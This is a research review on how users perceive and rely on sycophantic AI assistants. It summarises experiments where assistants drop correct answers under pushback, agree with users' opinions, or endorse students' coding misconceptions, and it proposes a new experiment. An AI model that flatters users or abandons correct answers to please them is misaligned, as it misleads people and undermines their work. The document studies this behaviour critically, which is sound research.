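One student in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) recalled a model that would "jump from pin number to pin number contradicting itself constantly". *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which examines students' conversations with ChatGPT, reports that students often caught wrong or contradictory answers and expressed frustration or asked ChatGPT to fix them. In some of these conversations, ChatGPT appears to capitulate, apologising and telling the student they are correct.

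Conversations like these show that users notice some reversals, but not how many they miss. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records contain what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. A student who types "thanks" after a reversal may believe the new answer, or may have given up on the assistant and opened a textbook.

### An assistant that comes round to the user's opinion

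Experiments can ask people about those beliefs directly. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Every assistant began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half of the assistants then gave only arguments for the participant's side, while the rest kept presenting both sides. Separately, half complimented the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and half were neutral and professional.

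Participants rated how authentic the assistant seemed, as opposed to artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang also looked at whether people who began with a positive or negative view of self-driving cars kept or strengthened it.

| Assistant | Authenticity (1–7) | Kept or strengthened their view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, adapted to the user | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary, stayed balanced | 4.03 | 60.4% |
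| Neutral, adapted to the user | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral, stayed balanced | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Adapting made a complimentary assistant seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic. This may be because people ask themselves why the assistant agrees. Compliments suggest that it wants to please, whereas agreement in a neutral tone could mean that the user has made a good case. One participant with a neutral, adaptive assistant thought it agreed because "I was making good points". Another, whose assistant both adapted and complimented him, compared it to a "yes man".

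The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The effect of adapting differed significantly between the two tones, but judging by the reported standard errors, neither the drop for complimentary assistants nor the rise for neutral ones would be significant on its own. Sun and Wang conclude that trust follows the same pattern, but they base this on a statistical model in which authenticity affects trust and do not report average trust for the four groups.

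Adapting had a clearer effect on how people felt about the conversation. Participants whose assistant stayed balanced were more irritated and defensive than those whose assistant adapted (2.75 versus 2.09). Even mentioning the other side can evidently annoy people a little, so insisting that they are wrong might annoy them more.

Many participants may not have noticed the adaptation. When asked whether the assistant's opinions had shifted towards theirs, people with adaptive assistants averaged 4.58 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.01 for people whose assistant had never shifted. Sun says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that shifts are harder to detect when the tone is neutral. That is plausible, but the published figures on noticing don't separate neutral assistants from complimentary ones.

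Sun and Wang's adaptive assistants differ from one that abandons a correct answer under pushback. They changed their responses because participants had stated an opinion when asked, not because anyone objected. They moved from a balanced overview to one side of it, so they did not contradict themselves outright. The topic also had no right answer. The researchers asked whether people intended to use the assistant again but did not observe whether they relied on it.

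### Answers that contradict each other

A contradiction about a fact is easier to recognise, because one of the two statements must be false. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the study of hedged medical answers, examined how users deal with such contradictions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their first study, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up messages, including "I think you are wrong. Try again".

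ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer when participants challenged it or just asked again. Some people trusted it less as a result, and participants said changed answers were one reason they felt less sure of their own final answers. A change could also make people more careful. One participant saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, spent three more rounds checking the details, and got the question right.

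In 44 of 47 cases, participants submitted the same answer after using follow-up messages as they had before. They also tended to accept ChatGPT's first answer. When that answer was wrong, they submitted it in 9 of 13 cases in the initial round. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing how people react when their own pushback changes an answer. But it had only 16 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of their loss of trust came from the reversals.

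In the second study, a controlled experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. They received no feedback. Some of the AI's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

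Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Contradictions helped some people, but most accepted the wrong answer even with the evidence against it in the same paragraph. Kim and colleagues studied contradictions that occurred naturally in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

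The AI in this experiment contradicted itself within a single response that nobody had challenged. Users might be more likely to notice a reversal under pushback, because they have asked for it and are waiting for the reply. The researchers also measured only whether people agreed with the contradictory response, not whether they trusted the AI less on later questions.

### Assistants that go along with a user's mistakes

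Researchers can see whether people act on bad advice by giving them a practical task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, but one endorsed the students' misconceptions about what was wrong, while the other usually corrected them.

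Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain not significantly different from zero. They relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but spent much more of their time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic one.

Yet they rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Half the students noticed no difference, and another five noticed only differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. The remaining seven described something like sycophancy. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

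These students did have some feedback, because they could run the program and see its scores. They also rated the program as more improved after using the corrective chatbot. But they often did not blame the sycophantic chatbot for the poorer result. One thought he had done worse because he had asked it uninformed questions. This kind of feedback shows that something went wrong but not whose fault it was, so it may be less likely to reveal a bad advisor than a message stating that the advisor's answer was wrong.

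Another student rated the corrective chatbot low on reliability because it had said, correctly, that the problem was overfitting (a model fitting its training data too closely), and he still believed it wasn't. He seems to have judged the chatbot by his own opinion, as people without feedback did in the experiments on agreement.

Twelve of the 24 participants said they had seen chatbots outside the study give inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them. Some described repeatedly asking "are you sure?" to little effect. People can evidently know assistants do this and still miss it while busy with a task. But Bo and colleagues' chatbot agreed with students from the beginning, so the students never saw it drop a correct answer. The researchers recorded reliance during the task and did not test whether it carried over to a later one.

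### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute for reliance

In two experiments on matters of opinion, people's ratings of the AI also didn't match their behaviour. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their rankings, compared with 35.0% when it didn't, and they moved further towards the AI's recommendation. Their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and intelligence did not detectably change.

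In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that always opposed their view, always supported it or stayed balanced. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot less but changed their opinions more after talking to it.

An assistant that holds firm might likewise annoy a user and still change the user's mind. The two experiments show that trust and reliance can diverge, but neither involved a reversal, so they don't show that the same would happen after one.

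### Do people judge machines as they judge human advisors?

Most experiments on advisors who change their answers used human advisors, or fictional ones that participants believed were human. How well the results apply to AI assistants depends partly on whether people hold machines to the same standards.

One view, usually called "computers are social actors", is that people apply social rules to computers, often without meaning to. Sun and Wang cite research in which people responded to compliments from a computer much as they do to those from a person. If the view is right, users should reciprocate an assistant's agreement, and onlookers should think less of an assistant that gives in.

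Sun and Wang also give a reason why machines might be different. A person has fairly stable beliefs, so a change of position reveals something about them, whereas an assistant can instantly change its tone and position to suit whatever the user types. A user who understands this may see a reversal as a sign that the assistant had no settled view, rather than as weakness or open-mindedness. That would be a good reason to discount its first answers as well as its second ones.

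*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) summarises forecasting research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make an error often used its advice less than a human's. A common explanation for this "algorithm aversion" is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a mistake stands out. On this account, a reversal could be especially damaging for an AI assistant, because it means at least one of its answers was wrong. But the paper also cites experiments by Logg and colleagues in which people followed algorithms more than they followed other people.

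Most of that research looked at single decisions. To see what happens over time, Leffrang and colleagues had participants forecast a river's water level in ten rounds and decide how high to stack sandbags. Each round followed the usual judge-advisor steps. Participants then learned the true level and lost money for every centimetre they were off. Half believed the advisor was an algorithm and half a human expert, but both groups saw the same numbers. The first piece of advice was very bad and the other nine were good. The analysis included 87 people.

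After the bad advice, the weight people gave to advice changed by about the same amount for the algorithm as for the expert. The estimate was imprecise, so a sizeable difference in either direction is possible. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight rose by about 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert. This difference was only borderline significant, though it became slightly larger and clearer after the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations. Everyone received bad advice at the start, so the experiment can't show whether people were recovering from the error or would have come to favour the algorithm anyway.

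In *When AI Persuades* (2026), participants' trust in an AI that explained its advice depended mainly on whether the current explanation was misleading. Trust gradually fell over a run of misleading explanations and recovered over a run of good ones. Giving way once might therefore have little lasting effect on trust if the assistant's next few answers seem good.

In the river experiment, however, people learned the truth after every round, so the advisor could regain their trust by being right. Users of assistants rarely find out, and without that feedback the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments ignored the assistant's record. An assistant that has given way therefore can't easily regain trust by being accurate, although it may not need to if users never lost trust in it.

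People's reactions to a bad forecast are also weak evidence of how they treat a machine that contradicts itself. The ball-and-pot game was a closer test. In that game, reversing the advice reduced compliance about as much when it came from a possibly biased computer as when it came from a possibly biased person, but no player had asked for the change.

### The missing experiment

A search in early December 2026 found no randomised experiment that had users challenge an assistant's correct answer, had the assistant either keep or abandon that answer, and then measured how much those users relied on the assistant. The search was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist. The table shows how the closest studies differ from this design.

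| Study | What led to the change or agreement | Could users learn the truth? | Was later reliance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang | Users gave an opinion when asked | The topic had no right answer | No, only intention to use it |
| Kim and colleagues, 16 people | Sometimes a challenge by the user | Sometimes, by checking sources | No |
| Kim and colleagues, 308 people | Nothing; one response contradicted itself | Sometimes, by following links | No |
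| Bo and colleagues | Users' misconceptions; the chatbot agreed from the start | Partly, from the program's scores | Only during the same task |
| Sen and Lee | A script; the chatbot corrected itself | Yes, from the correction | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructions to take one side throughout | The disputes had no agreed answer | No, only intention to use it |
| Jones and colleagues | Nothing; the assistant defended one answer | Yes, in the groups with feedback | Yes |

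Jones and colleagues' method would be a good starting point because it measures whether people follow the assistant on a new question, but it would need to be changed to let the assistant give way. Participants would answer a factual question, see the assistant give a different and correct answer, and object. The experimenters would then randomly decide whether the assistant kept its answer or abandoned it. People who object are probably surer of themselves than those who don't, so randomizing after the objection would make participants who saw the assistant hold firm comparable to those who saw it give way. On the next question, the assistant would disagree with everyone, and the researchers would count how many people in each group switched to its answer.

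Experimenters would have to instruct the assistant whether to give way or hold firm. If they waited for it to give way on its own, it would do so mostly on questions where it was unsure, and participants might lose trust because its first answer had sounded hesitant. Experimenters should also avoid telling participants to object, since someone playing a part may not feel vindicated when the assistant says "you're right".

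The experiment would also need questions that the assistant first answered wrongly, so that giving way corrected the mistake. If users relied on the assistant equally whether the change made its answer right or wrong, they would be responding to the change itself. Telling half the participants the correct answers would show whether knowing them alters that response. Another group could read the same conversations without taking part, to test whether observers judge a reversal more harshly than the people who asked for it.

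Suppose 60% of people follow the assistant on the next question after it holds firm, and 50% after it gives way. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With groups of 56, roughly the size of Sun and Wang's, they could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.
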